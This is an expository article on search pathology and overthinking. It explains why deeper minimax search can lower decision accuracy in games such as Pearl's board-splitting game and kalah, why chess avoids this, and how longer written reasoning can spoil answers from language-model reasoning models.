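# When more deliberation lowers decision quality: search pathology and overthinking

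## What it means for more thinking to make a decision worse

Search pathology and overthinking are cases in which a decision procedure makes worse choices after more computation. Researchers have reported them in game-playing programs, in planners that search for a path, and in language models that reason in writing before they answer. With 14 moves left in a board-splitting game that Nau analysed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), a program that looks one move ahead finds the winning move 60.1% of the time. When it looks 12 moves ahead, it finds that move 50.1% of the time, about the same as a coin flip.

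Results of this kind contradicted what almost everyone in the field believed. Chess and checkers programs had improved as faster machines let them search deeper, and the same seemed likely for other games. Then Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that on an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice "more and more random" unless the search reaches the end of the game. Beal found the effect independently at about the same time, according to *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018). Language models have a similar but shorter history. Letting them write more before answering raised their scores in mathematics and programming, and reports of harm came later.

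Deliberation here means computation done on a decision before acting, without gathering new evidence from the world. A doctor who rereads a patient's chart is deliberating, whereas ordering another blood test would be gathering evidence.

### Options, values and estimates

Each option open to a decision-maker has a true value, which is how good its outcome would actually be. The decision-maker rarely knows the true values, so it estimates them and takes the option with the highest estimate. Decision accuracy is the share of decisions in which no option has a higher true value than the chosen one.

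The quality of a decision is different from the accuracy of the estimates behind it. Suppose one route to the airport takes 40 minutes and another takes 45. Someone who estimates 60 and 65 minutes is far off but still picks the faster route, while someone who estimates 43 and 42 is within three minutes on both but picks the slower one. Errors in the estimates make the decision worse only when they change how the options rank. Zuckerman and colleagues describe experiments by Sadikov and others on the chess endgame of king and rook against king, where deeper search could even make the estimated values less accurate while improving the choice of move. The errors were in the same direction across neighbouring positions, so they didn't change the ranking.

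In a two-player game, the options are moves, and a game tree shows where they lead. Each node is a position, and each branch is a move to a new position. The tree grows so fast that two possible moves per turn lead to 16,384 final positions after 14 turns, and 30 possible moves per turn lead to about 590 trillion after ten. Programs therefore look ahead a limited number of moves, called the search depth, and then apply an evaluation function, which quickly estimates how good a position is. A crude evaluation function for chess adds up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn.

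### Minimax on a tree of seven positions

Minimax search is the standard way to choose a move from those estimates. Max is the player choosing a move, Min is the opponent, and higher values are better for Max. In a small example from Zuckerman and colleagues, Max is at A and can move to B or C. Min can then move to D or E from B, or to F or G from C. The search stops there, and the evaluation function scores D at −5, E at 2, F at 3 and G at 1.

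The values now pass back up. Min moves at B and prefers the lower number, so B is worth −5. At C, Min would pick G, so C is worth 1. Max takes the higher value and moves to C.

The general rule repeats those two steps at any depth. Write V(n, d) for the value of position n when the search goes d moves further:

- V(n, 0) is the evaluation function's estimate for n. If the game is over at n, V is the actual result, whatever d is.
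- If it is Max's turn at n, V(n, d) is the largest V(m, d − 1) among the positions m that one move can reach.
- If it is Min's turn, V(n, d) is the smallest.

The rule finds an optimal move if the search reaches the end of every line. If the search stops earlier, the rule treats estimates, such as the −5 at D, exactly as it would treat real results.

Suppose that guess is wrong and D is really worth 4. Then B is worth 2, which beats C, so Max has made the wrong move. An error of the same size at F, with a true value of 12 instead of 3, would have changed nothing, because Min would never go there. So the effect of an error depends on where it occurs as well as its size.

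Max could also have stopped one move earlier and applied the evaluation function to B and C directly. Looking deeper replaces two estimates of nearby positions with four estimates of more distant ones, combined by taking minimums and then a maximum. People expected this to improve decisions because the distant positions are closer to the end of the game and usually easier to judge. Search pathology is a fall in decision accuracy as the search goes deeper.

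### What a reasoning model does before it answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and all the preceding text influences the next token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. Each written step becomes input to later steps, which lets the model carry out a long calculation in pieces but also means that a mistake can affect the steps after it. Reasoning length, the number of tokens before the answer, is loosely analogous to depth in a game search, though the model has no explicit tree of positions and no fixed rule for passing values back up.

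*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how early reasoning models use this text to try several strategies, break steps into smaller ones and check their own results. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. In later ones, the model counted objects, worked backwards by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals.

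### Three claims behind one word

People call this overthinking, but they use the same word for at least three claims:

- extra thinking adds nothing and wastes effort;
- extra thinking improves the choice by less than it costs;
- extra thinking makes the choice worse, even if it costs nothing.

We can tell harmful thinking from thinking that is wasted or takes too much time or computation by imagining that computation is free and instant. Waste and excessive use would then stop mattering, but harmful thinking would still make the decision worse.

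When asked to add 2 and 3, the model wasted 862 tokens after it had the answer, but it kept the answer. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases. They also trained QwQ-32B-Preview to be briefer, which cut its output by 48.6% on a set of competition problems with no loss of accuracy. These results are good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it made answers worse. Their efficiency score counts a response as a success if any solution in it is right, so a response that reaches the right answer and then abandons it can score as well as one that keeps it.

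More search can improve the chosen action and still not be worth the time it takes. Suppose a delivery firm's planning software saves ten minutes of driving with its first minute of search, three with its second and half a minute with its third. If the van has to wait while the software runs, the third minute of search loses half a minute overall, although the route is still getting better. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the value of the time and other resources the computation uses. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for domains where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not economically worthwhile. Users can stop an anytime algorithm at any point and get the best answer so far, which makes the trade-off between better answers and more computation explicit.

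Writing on language models often conflates wasted thinking with harmful thinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), for example, counts any tokens that bring "marginal or no performance gains" as overthinking. That definition is reasonable for someone trying to cut a computing bill, but it leaves out cases where the extra tokens lower performance.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) distinguish the accuracy-effort trade-off, in which people accept a slightly worse answer to save work, from less-is-more effects, in which more information or computation does harm "independent of costs". Much of their evidence concerns leaving out information rather than deliberating less, but one comparison nearly holds the information fixed. Across 20 data sets, multiple regression and a rule called tallying both used 7.7 clues on average to make predictions such as which of two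 high schools had more dropouts. Regression calculated a weight for each clue, while tallying only counted them. Regression fitted the known cases better but predicted new ones worse, because its weights also fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate wasteful from harmful reasoning in language models. They cut a model's written reasoning at each line break, make the model answer from the reasoning so far, and note where the correct answer first appears. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the model's final answer is correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

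Longer reasoning can raise a model's overall accuracy even when it causes harmful overthinking on some questions. On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, a model called MM-Eureka got 67.9% right when Caldarella and colleagues made it answer at once and 72.8% right at its usual reasoning length. On 9.6% of the questions, though, it reached a right answer while reasoning and then finished with a wrong one. The same can happen in games, where "local pathology" refers to positions in which deeper search hurts even though it helps in the game overall. To show that longer reasoning lowers overall accuracy, an experiment has to find that the extra reasoning spoils more answers than it corrects.

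*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests for inverse scaling, a drop in performance as some resource grows, in this case reasoning length. The study counted a drop in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests as reasoning lengthened, and it fell on tasks that the researchers had designed to elicit such drops. These results establish that longer reasoning can do harm, but they are little evidence of how common that harm is in ordinary use.

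Harm is the main subject from here on. Waste and cost come in where they bear on when to stop.

### One method's curve and the best achievable curve

More computation can make a method's decisions worse over one range and better over another. For minimax with one evaluation function, playing the board-splitting game with 14 moves left, decision accuracy starts at about 60%, falls to about 50% as computation increases, and then jumps to 100% when the search gets close enough to the end of the game to settle every line of play.

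We can add a second curve to the same graph, showing the accuracy of the best program that uses a given amount of computation or less. This curve can stay level but can't fall, because a program with time to look 12 moves ahead can look one move ahead and leave the remaining time unused. Where the minimax curve has fallen to 50%, the second curve is still at 60% or higher.

More computation may well allow better decisions under a different rule. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, replaced the minimum and maximum with a rule that treats the estimates as probabilities of winning. On games where searching deeper made minimax's choices worse, the new rule avoided this decline and chose correctly more often. The same point applies to regression and tallying, since anyone with the computing power to run a regression can also count clues.

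In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call the programs on the second curve bounded-optimal. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for the machine it runs on and the tasks it faces. An agent may have no way of knowing which program meets this standard, and being free to stop early is of limited use if it can't tell when to stop.

Measurements on reasoning models show how wide that gap could be. Caldarella and colleagues compared the models' usual behaviour with a hypothetical version that stops at the first point where the answer is correct, which scored nearly 10 points higher on average. Nobody could deploy this version because it needs the answer key to know when to stop, so its score does not belong on the second curve. Its score is the highest that any stopping rule could reach with the same written reasoning, and a real rule might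 recover most of the difference or hardly any.

A fall in one method's curve could therefore mean two things. There might be a limit on how much computation a rational agent should want, even when computation is free, or that particular method might just use computation badly. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what causes the fall in each kind of procedure, and whether an agent without the answer key can avoid it.

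## How minimax search can amplify errors as it looks deeper

Nau and Beal both came across search pathology while looking for a theory of why deeper search helps. The only evidence that it did came from experience with game-playing programs, and Nau knew of no earlier theoretical work on the question when he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (1979). B. Chandrasekaran had suggested that he investigate "when n+1 level search is better than n." Beal wanted to improve a chess program with methods that would also work for other games. He asked how much more reliable a position's value becomes when a program computes it by looking ahead. He concluded in 1980 that it becomes slightly less reliable, and an edited version of this work appears in *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999).

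### One extra level of search

Suppose every position is either a win or a loss for Max under perfect play, and each position offers two moves. The evaluation function mislabels a position with probability e, which is below 0.5, and its errors are independent. Zuckerman and colleagues use this model to compare two ways of judging a position where it is Max's turn. The program can apply the evaluation function to the position itself, which gives the wrong label with probability e. Or it can apply the function to the two positions Max could move to and take the maximum, so that Max's position counts as a win if either is labeled a win.

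How often the second method goes wrong depends on what the two positions really are:

| Positions Max can move to | When the search is wrong | Probability | If e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wins | Both labels are wrong | e² | 0.01 |
| One win, one loss | The win has the wrong label and the loss has the right one | e(1 − e) | 0.09 |
| Both losses | At least one label is wrong | 1 − (1 − e)² | 0.19 |

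When Max is to move, searching one level deeper reduces the error if Max has a winning move and nearly doubles it if both moves lose. The search gives the position the higher of the two moves' values, so one move that looks like a win makes the position look won. If Max has a winning move, mistaking it for a loss causes an error only if the other move also looks like a loss. If both moves lose, mistaking either one for a win causes an error. The same happens on Min's turns when both moves lead to wins for Max, so deeper search adds error wherever the player to move will lose whatever they do.

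Zuckerman and colleagues point out that any game both players can win must contain positions where every move loses. If the player to move always had a winning move, the other player could never win. These positions also occur where a program most needs to be right. A winning move puts the opponent in such a position unless it ends the game, so searching one level deeper makes the move's estimated value less reliable.

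With the same numbers, looking one level further never helps Max choose between a winning move and a losing move, and it can make the choice worse. Suppose Max picks at random when both moves have the same label. The chance of picking the winning move is then 1 minus the average of the two error probabilities. If the program labels the two positions directly, both errors are 0.1 and it is right 90% of the time. If it looks one level further, the error on the winning move rises to 0.19. The error on the losing move falls to 0.01 if Min has two winning replies to it, but only to 0.09 if Min has one. The program is then right 90% of the time when Min has two winning replies and 86% of the time when Min has one.

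Errors don't have to keep growing, though. If Max is losing but Min has two winning replies to each of Max's moves, looking two levels ahead reduces the error on Max's position from 0.1 to about 0.02. Whether errors grow or shrink over many levels depends on how often each kind of position occurs.

### Many levels of search

Beal's model settles this by assuming that the share of positions that are lost for the player to move, x, is the same at every level. A position is lost if all of its b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so x must satisfy

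(1 − x)^b = x.

With two moves per position, the fraction of lost positions, x, is about 0.382. Another 47.2% of positions have exactly one winning move, and 14.6% have two. If errors are rare, one level of search roughly doubles the error probability at lost positions, leaves it about the same where there is one winning move, and nearly eliminates it where there are two. On average, one level of search multiplies the error probability by 2 × 0.382 + 0.472, or about 1.24.

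Each further level multiplies the error rate by the same factor, which is larger when there are more moves to choose from. Beal gives factors of 1.62 for five moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for 40. With 40 moves, an evaluation function that is wrong once in 10,000 positions would produce an error rate of about 0.6% after four levels.

These multipliers apply only while errors are rare. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) drops that restriction and tracks false wins and false losses separately. In games where both sides have an equal chance of winning, the probability of error converges to 0.5 as the search gets deeper, which makes the search useless.

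Beal found his result disappointing. Minimax clearly worked in real chess programs, so he concluded that the model was missing some essential property of real game trees. He listed six possible explanations. For example, errors might depend on the true values, or two possible values might be too few. He also wondered whether the error in a position's value was the right thing to measure, since a player only has to choose a move.

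Nau ruled out that last explanation as a general answer by calculating how often the program chooses the right move. In his 1980 summary, he considered infinite trees in which every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones. The evaluation function returns one of finitely many scores, and its errors are again independent. He proved that for almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the same as choosing moves at random. On the simplest of these trees, with one good move and one bad one, he tried five evaluation functions, and the chance approached 50% with all of them.

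The decline occurs because deeper search makes it more likely that all the available moves get the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random. Deeper search collects more estimates, but Nau's thesis explains that on some trees the real information gets "lost in errors and noise".

### Pearl's board-splitting game

The board-splitting game is a better test than Nau's trees because it has actual rules and an obvious evaluation function. Someone could object that Nau chose his trees for mathematical convenience and assumed how the evaluation function would err. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, invented the board-splitting game to study the efficiency of search procedures, not to demonstrate pathology.

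Each square of the board contains a 1 or a 0, assigned at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what remains in half horizontally and discards one half. They take turns until a single square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1, and otherwise the other player wins. A game of 14 moves starts with a board of 128 by 128 squares.

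The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s, since more of them is better for the player who will move last, whom Nau calls Max. The game is a real contest only near a critical share of 1s on the starting board. On a large board, Max almost certainly has a forced win above that share, and Min almost certainly has one below it. The critical share solves the same equation as in Beal's model, (1 − x)^b = x, because only that share keeps the balance between wins and losses stable from one level to the next. Nau therefore filled the boards with 1s at a rate of 0.382, the solution for two moves per turn (b = 2).

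In 1982, Nau derived the exact probability of a correct decision when one move wins and the other loses. The table gives some of his results with 14 moves left. Its third column shows how often counting the 1s, without any search, correctly distinguishes a won position of the given size from a lost one.

| Moves searched | Squares in each position evaluated | Accuracy of the count alone | Accuracy of the decision |
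|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| 8 | 64 | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 16 | 84.9% | 54.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 90.2% | 55.2% |
| 12 | 4 | 94.7% | 50.1% |
| 13 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The table shows that search can be pathological even when the evaluation function becomes more accurate towards the end of the game. A program that searches 12 moves ahead makes the worst decisions in the table, although the counts it works from are very good guides on their own. Some readers of Nau's earlier work had suggested that this increase in accuracy is why chess programs avoid pathology.

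The four-square positions at the end of that search show how this can happen. Min chooses one half, then Max chooses a square from it, so Max wins if each half contains a 1. A count of 3 or 4 guarantees a win for Max, and a count of 0 or 1 guarantees a loss. A count of 2 doesn't determine the result, because Max wins only if the two 1s are in different halves.

As minimax passes the counts up the tree, it discards the low counts on Max's turns and the high ones on Min's. Almost all the values that reach the top are 2, whether the move wins or loses. The two moves tie about 99.8% of the time, which is why the accuracy is 50.1%. Searching one move further removes the ambiguity, because each position then has two squares and it is Max's turn, so Max wins if either contains a 1. A program that looks only one move ahead compares two counts of around 3,100, which are rarely equal, though they are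 a poor guide to who is winning.

According to Nau, Pearl showed that for a certain class of games, the evaluation function's error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to prevent the decline. In the table, the error of the count alone falls from 39.9% to 5.3% over 11 levels, a factor of less than eight. Halving it at each level would have reduced it by a factor of about 2,000.

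Pathology doesn't appear in short games. With five moves left, searching one, two and three moves ahead gives accuracies of 84.9%, 87.2% and 89.3%. Deeper search generally helps when about seven or fewer moves remain, but it lowers accuracy more often in longer games. Nau expected the pathology to continue in games longer than 15 moves, the most he could analyse, but he had no proof. His simulations of 3,200 games of each length up to 14 moves gave results within 4% of his calculations.

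### More moves per position

Nau's 1983 theorem covers a much wider range of games and evaluation functions, on three conditions:

- Every position has the same number of moves, b, and the search stops before the end of the game.
- Every position, however bad, has a probability of at least c of getting the highest score that the evaluation function can give.
- The scores of other positions at the same depth have only a limited influence on that probability. Whatever they are, they can reduce it by no more than a fixed factor p, so it never falls below c/p.

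If c/p is greater than the critical share for b, the probability that all the moves tie approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. The critical share falls as the number of moves grows, from 0.382 for two moves to 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for 50. So for any fixed c and p, pathology is certain once each position has enough moves.

An example with five moves per position, where the critical share is 0.245, shows why the ties build up. Suppose each position at the end of the search independently has a 0.3 probability of getting the top score, meaning the best possible result for whichever player makes the last move in the search. That player needs only one top score among the five options, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. One level higher, the opponent will avoid a top score unless all five options have one, which happens with probability 0.832⁵, or 0.40.

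Two levels of minimax therefore raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.40. Two more raise it to 0.66, and another two to 0.98. Soon every move available at the top looks like a certain win for the same player, so the scores can't be used to choose between moves. If the probability starts below the critical share, the same calculation lowers it towards zero instead, and the theorem no longer guarantees ties.

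The theorem's conditions are sufficient for pathology but not necessary. Pearl's game doesn't meet the second condition, because a board of only winning squares can't be a lost position, so lost positions never get the top score. Pathology still appeared when each position had more moves. Nau simulated versions of the game in which players cut the board into more than two pieces, and in each game he compared one winning move with one losing move, so that guessing would always score 50%. With two pieces and seven moves left, increasing the search depth from one to five raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.1%. The same increase in depth lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 62.4% with three pieces, and from 59.4% to 53.8% with five.

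Mutchler (1991), in *The Multi-Player Version of Minimax Displays Game-Tree Pathology*, showed that maxⁿ, the usual generalisation of minimax to games with more than two players, has the same problem. In maxⁿ, each position has a separate value for every player, and the player to move takes the option with the highest value for themselves.

The most doubtful of Nau's conditions for real games is the limit on how much positions at the same depth can depend on one another. In Pearl's game, one half of the board gives no information about the other half, but in chess a single move usually changes little, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. When Nau filled the boards so that neighbouring positions had similar strengths, the pathology disappeared.

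Nau and others returned to the question in 2010. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they concluded that the effect is strongest when there are many moves per position, when the evaluation function has few distinct values, and when nearby positions differ widely in value. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes search pathology as infrequent in practice.

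## Why deeper search helps in chess and most real games

Chess programs play much better when they look further ahead. Ken Thompson measured the gain by playing versions of Belle, the 1980 computer world champion, against each other. The versions differed only in how many plies (moves by one side) they searched. Kaindl's *Minimaxing* (1988) gives their ratings on the Elo scale, where a player 250 points ahead can expect to score about 81%.

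| Plies searched | Rating | Gain from the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1091 | |
| 4 | 1332 | 241 |
| 5 | 1500 | 168 |
| 6 | 1714 | 214 |
| 7 | 2052 | 338 |
| 8 | 2320 | 268 |

The gains do not appear to shrink between three and eight plies. They must shrink eventually, because no program can do better than perfect play, and Kaindl doubted that they could be used to predict how fast a machine must be to beat the human world champion. They also come from one old program playing near-copies of itself, so they are a poor guide to how much an extra ply helps a modern engine. But deeper search clearly improved play. Nau noted in 1982 that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if this meant using a faster and less accurate evaluation function.

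Real games must therefore have some property that the models of pathology lack. Evaluation functions that get more accurate towards the end of the game are probably not the explanation, since they didn't prevent pathology in Pearl's game. The experts Nau consulted rejected this explanation for chess, where evaluation functions are notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

### Neighbouring positions with similar values

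Nau made the pathology disappear by giving neighbouring positions similar strengths, in what he called incremental games. These have the same rules as Pearl's game and the same evaluation function, a count of the 1s, and differ only in how the board is filled.

Nau gave each branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random. A position's strength is the sum of the values on the path from the start of the game to that position. A final square contains a 1 if its strength is positive and a 0 otherwise. Each move therefore changes the strength by one point, so two positions one move away from the same position differ by at most two points.

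The table compares the two games with 14 moves left. The figures for the incremental games come from 3,200 simulated games.

| Moves searched | Decision accuracy in Pearl's game | Decision accuracy in incremental games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Similarity helps because a lost position then usually leads to positions that the opponent can win in several ways. The second level of search then tends to correct the errors introduced by the first, as in the earlier example where the opponent had two winning replies to each move.

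Kaindl pointed out that the count is also a better guide in the incremental games to begin with, as the first row of the table shows. That may be part of why search does well there. But the count doesn't improve faster towards the end of these games than it does in Pearl's game. Between 14 moves left and three moves left, its error without search falls from 12.3% to 4.0%, a factor of about three, while in Pearl's game it falls by a factor of more than seven.

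Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough for this explanation to work. He found it hard to imagine a chess position so strong that a stupid move couldn't spoil it. Kaindl replied that a program that examines every legal move spends most of its time on the consequences of stupid moves. By the end of such a line, one side is usually so far ahead that another mistake wouldn't change who is winning. Beal had checked the endgame of king and pawn against king, for which a complete database of correct results exists, and concluded that positions there were similar enough to make search beneficial. This is direct evidence, but it covers only a very small part of chess.

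### Estimates with more than two values

Beal's model has only wins and losses, and the evaluation function is equally likely to mistake one for the other in every position. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) instead lets the value of a position be any real number and adds Gaussian noise to the evaluation, so small errors are common and large ones are rare. The pathology disappears in this model, even though the typical size of the error is the same at every depth and neighbouring positions have independent values.

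An evaluation error of a given size is less likely to confuse a win with a loss when the position is further from even. Suppose that positive values are wins and that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A position worth 0.5 will look like a loss 31% of the time, while a position worth 2 will look like a loss only 2% of the time. So the evaluation function makes fewer serious mistakes if the search ends at positions that are clearly won or lost.

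Deeper search tends to end at more clearly decided positions. Luštrek argues in *Pathology in heuristic search* that one move can change a position's value only so much, so the positions just after a balanced one must be nearly balanced too, while positions many moves later can be clearly decided. Luštrek and colleagues found that the resulting drop in confusion about who is winning outweighed the growth of errors that Beal had discovered.

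This fits Kaindl's description of chess. The evaluation function may be no more accurate late in the game, but most positions at the end of a search strongly favour one side. Its scores therefore show quite reliably whether each position is better or worse than the best line found so far, which is often all the search requires.

Having more than two values helps only if there are enough of them. Luštrek's doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007), shows that minimax narrows the range of values as it passes them up the tree, much as it did with the counts on four-square boards in Pearl's game. If the range starts small, only two values remain after a few levels, and the search then behaves as it does in Beal's model.

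The narrowing is faster when each position has more moves, since minimax keeps one value and discards the others, and slower when neighbouring positions have similar values. This may help explain an old disagreement about whether evaluation functions with more values prevent pathology. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Pearl, Bratko and Gams compared functions that had two values with ones that had more, and concluded that the extra values didn't prevent it. Scheucher and Kaindl later simulated functions with many values and found that deeper search reduced error sharply.

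Luštrek also explains how taking a maximum can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose that Max has two moves and one is truly better. If the program underestimates the better move, the estimate for the other move may be higher, which raises the maximum towards the true value. If the program overestimates the better move, the other estimate adds to the error only if it is even higher, which is less likely. The second move therefore corrects errors more often than it adds to them, and this repeats at each level.

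### Positions that a program can judge exactly

Pearl preferred another explanation. Every line of play in his game has the same length, but a chess game can end early in checkmate or stalemate. He called these endings traps. A program can score a trap exactly instead of estimating its value. Deeper searches find more traps, and their exact values can compensate for errors in the estimates for other positions.

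Pearl's game has no early endings, but Abramson, in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, could still test the idea on it because some boards are obviously won long before the last move. If a board has a complete row of 1s, for instance, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row at every cut and so guarantee that the final square is a 1. A complete column of 0s guarantees a win for the other player in the same way. Abramson's evaluation function gave these boards, and boards with a diagonal of 1s, the most extreme scores possible. For every other board, it counted the 1s, as Nau had done.

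Abramson then played 100 random games at each search depth, with one player searching to that depth, the other looking only at the next moves, and both using the same evaluation function. The new function was not pathological in any setting where simple counting was. It also did better in a smaller game where simple counting wasn't pathological. The player who searched to level 10 of a 12-level tree won 90 of 100 games with the new function and 66 with simple counting.

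The sample of 100 games is small, and wins are a less direct measure than decision accuracy. The new function also favours the player who moves second, because only that player can win with a diagonal. Still, Abramson's experiment shows that recognising some decided positions can be enough to prevent pathology, even if neighbouring positions are unrelated.

Early endings in the strict sense are probably too rare to explain much about chess. Kaindl cites statistics from the program MERLIN at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, which suggest that finished games usually make up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search. Search is also very useful when it reaches no finished games.

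Kaindl proposed a broader version of the idea. A typical evaluation function for chess mostly adds up the values of the pieces on the board. It works fairly well in quiet positions, where no immediate sequence of moves would change the total much, but badly when, for example, White's rook is about to capture Black's queen. The total still includes the queen's nine points. A search one ply deeper includes the capture and corrects the estimate. Further plies uncover less obvious threats, such as a pawn move that attacks two rooks at once.

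Kaindl called a position n-ply-quiescent if the evaluation function gives it the same value as a full search n plies deep would. In his model, the evaluation function makes fewer errors in quiescent positions than in others, and most positions are not quiescent. He couldn't analyse the model mathematically, so Scheucher and Kaindl (1989) simulated it in *The Reason for the Benefits of Minimax Search*. They report that its behaviour generally matches practice quite well.

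### Errors that leave the ranking intact

In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko explain why deeper search can improve the choice of moves but not the estimates of positions in the king and rook versus king endgame. They took a database of the number of moves to checkmate from every position and added Gaussian noise to these numbers, with standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves. They then ran minimax on the noisy values to depths of up to 32 plies and compared the results with the true values.

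Deeper search didn't make the estimates much more accurate. When the noise was below three moves, the error fell slightly, stayed level or grew, and with more noise it only grew. This happened even though both standard explanations for the success of minimax applied to the endgame Sadikov and colleagues had chosen, because neighbouring positions have related values and White can easily blunder.

The reason was a bias that search added to all the estimates. White wants to reach checkmate in as few moves as possible, so the search takes the minimum estimate on White's turns. Suppose two moves both lead to checkmate in ten, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one move. The program picks the lower estimate, which favors errors on the low side, so the result will be 9.44 on average. On Black's turn, one level higher, the search takes the maximum, but this can't undo the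 bias because nearly all the values it chooses from are already too low.

The same example shows how an estimate can become more useful without becoming more accurate. The lower estimate is biased by 0.56 moves, but its standard deviation is 0.83, compared with 1 for a single estimate. These effects cancel exactly, so its typical distance from the true value is unchanged. But if every option has the same bias, only the variation can put them in the wrong order, so reducing it makes the ranking more reliable.

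When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply as the search went deeper, at least at first. They also played out all 25,233 winning positions against a perfect defender and counted how many moves White wasted. With noise below three moves, White wasted fewer moves as the search deepened, but the improvement stopped before play became perfect, at a depth that depended on the evaluation function. With noise above three moves, White couldn't force checkmate within the 50 moves allowed.

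The shared bias supports Beal's suspicion that the error in a position's value was the wrong thing to measure, but it can't explain why chess avoids the pathology that Nau found in the choice of moves. The bias might also vary between moves in programs that search some lines further than others. Sadikov and colleagues searched only lines that ended with White's move, and left searches that mix lines ending with White's and Black's moves for later work.

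### Pathology in chess endgames and kalah

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined the main explanations in simulations, which linked pathology to many moves per position, few evaluation values and little similarity between neighbouring positions. They measured pathology by dividing decision accuracy at one search depth by accuracy one level deeper, so a ratio above 1 means that the extra level did harm. In Pearl's game with 14 moves left, searching 12 moves ahead instead of 11 lowers accuracy from 55.2% to 50.1%, a ratio of 1.10.

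According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study also showed that two other protective factors are special cases of similarity. One is that players can often reach the same position by different routes, so neighbouring positions share some of the same later positions. The other is that the program can evaluate some positions much more reliably than others at the same level. Pearl's traps seem to fit here, since we can think of a finished game as a tree in which every later position has the same value.

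Nau and colleagues then looked for pathology in real games and found some in all three they tried: chess (two endgames), kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search did harm in between 5.5% and 9.2% of the chess positions, although it helped in the endgames as a whole. These percentages measure how common such positions are, not how much they reduced accuracy. They are also specific to endgames, where a database can establish which moves are correct.

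Kalah was the first real game in which anyone found pathology throughout. Players take turns picking up the seeds from one of their pits and dropping them one at a time into the following pits, trying to collect more seeds than their opponent. The pathology appeared only when there were enough possible moves per position.

The researchers had also changed the rules of kalah to make it easier to study. Their version lasted a fixed number of moves instead of ending when one player ran out of seeds. Players could choose an empty pit, which did nothing, so every position had the same number of available moves. They also didn't get the usual extra turn for dropping the last seed into their own store. The first change removed early endings, which Pearl thought protected games from pathology. The results therefore show that a game very close to a real one can be pathological throughout, but they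 don't establish this for kalah as people play it.

### Which explanation does the most work

The similarity of neighbouring positions is probably the main reason why chess as a whole isn't pathological. Pearl's game and the incremental games provide an unusually clean comparison because they have the same rules, number of moves per turn and evaluation function. Changing only how the board was filled raised accuracy from 50.1% to 98.1% in a 12-move search. Abramson's comparison is almost as clean, but it depends on recognising guaranteed wins, which a chess program can seldom do in the middle of a game.

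The main rival explanation is the real-valued model, which avoids pathology without any similarity between neighbouring positions, so Beal's result depended heavily on treating every mistake as a confusion between a win and a loss. Chess programs have both many-valued evaluation functions and positions that resemble their neighbours, so we can't infer from their success how much each contributes. But similarity matters more when there are many moves per position, as in chess, because it slows the loss of distinct values.

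Neither explanation fully accounts for how much Belle gained from each ply. Kaindl objected that accuracy in the incremental games improves only modestly with depth, whereas the improvement in chess is dramatic. Small gains in accuracy may explain part of the difference because they add up over a game. If mistakes are independent, a player who is right 98% of the time makes 40 decisions without a mistake in 45% of games, and a player who is right 99% of the time does so in 67%.

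Tactics probably account for much of the rest. A program that only adds up the pieces misses every threat not yet carried out, and each extra ply lets it find more of them. Forced sequences of moves matter less in backgammon, and Kaindl notes that Hans Berliner's very successful backgammon program of 1980 relied mainly on knowledge about positions rather than search.

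## Whether other ways of combining values remove the effect

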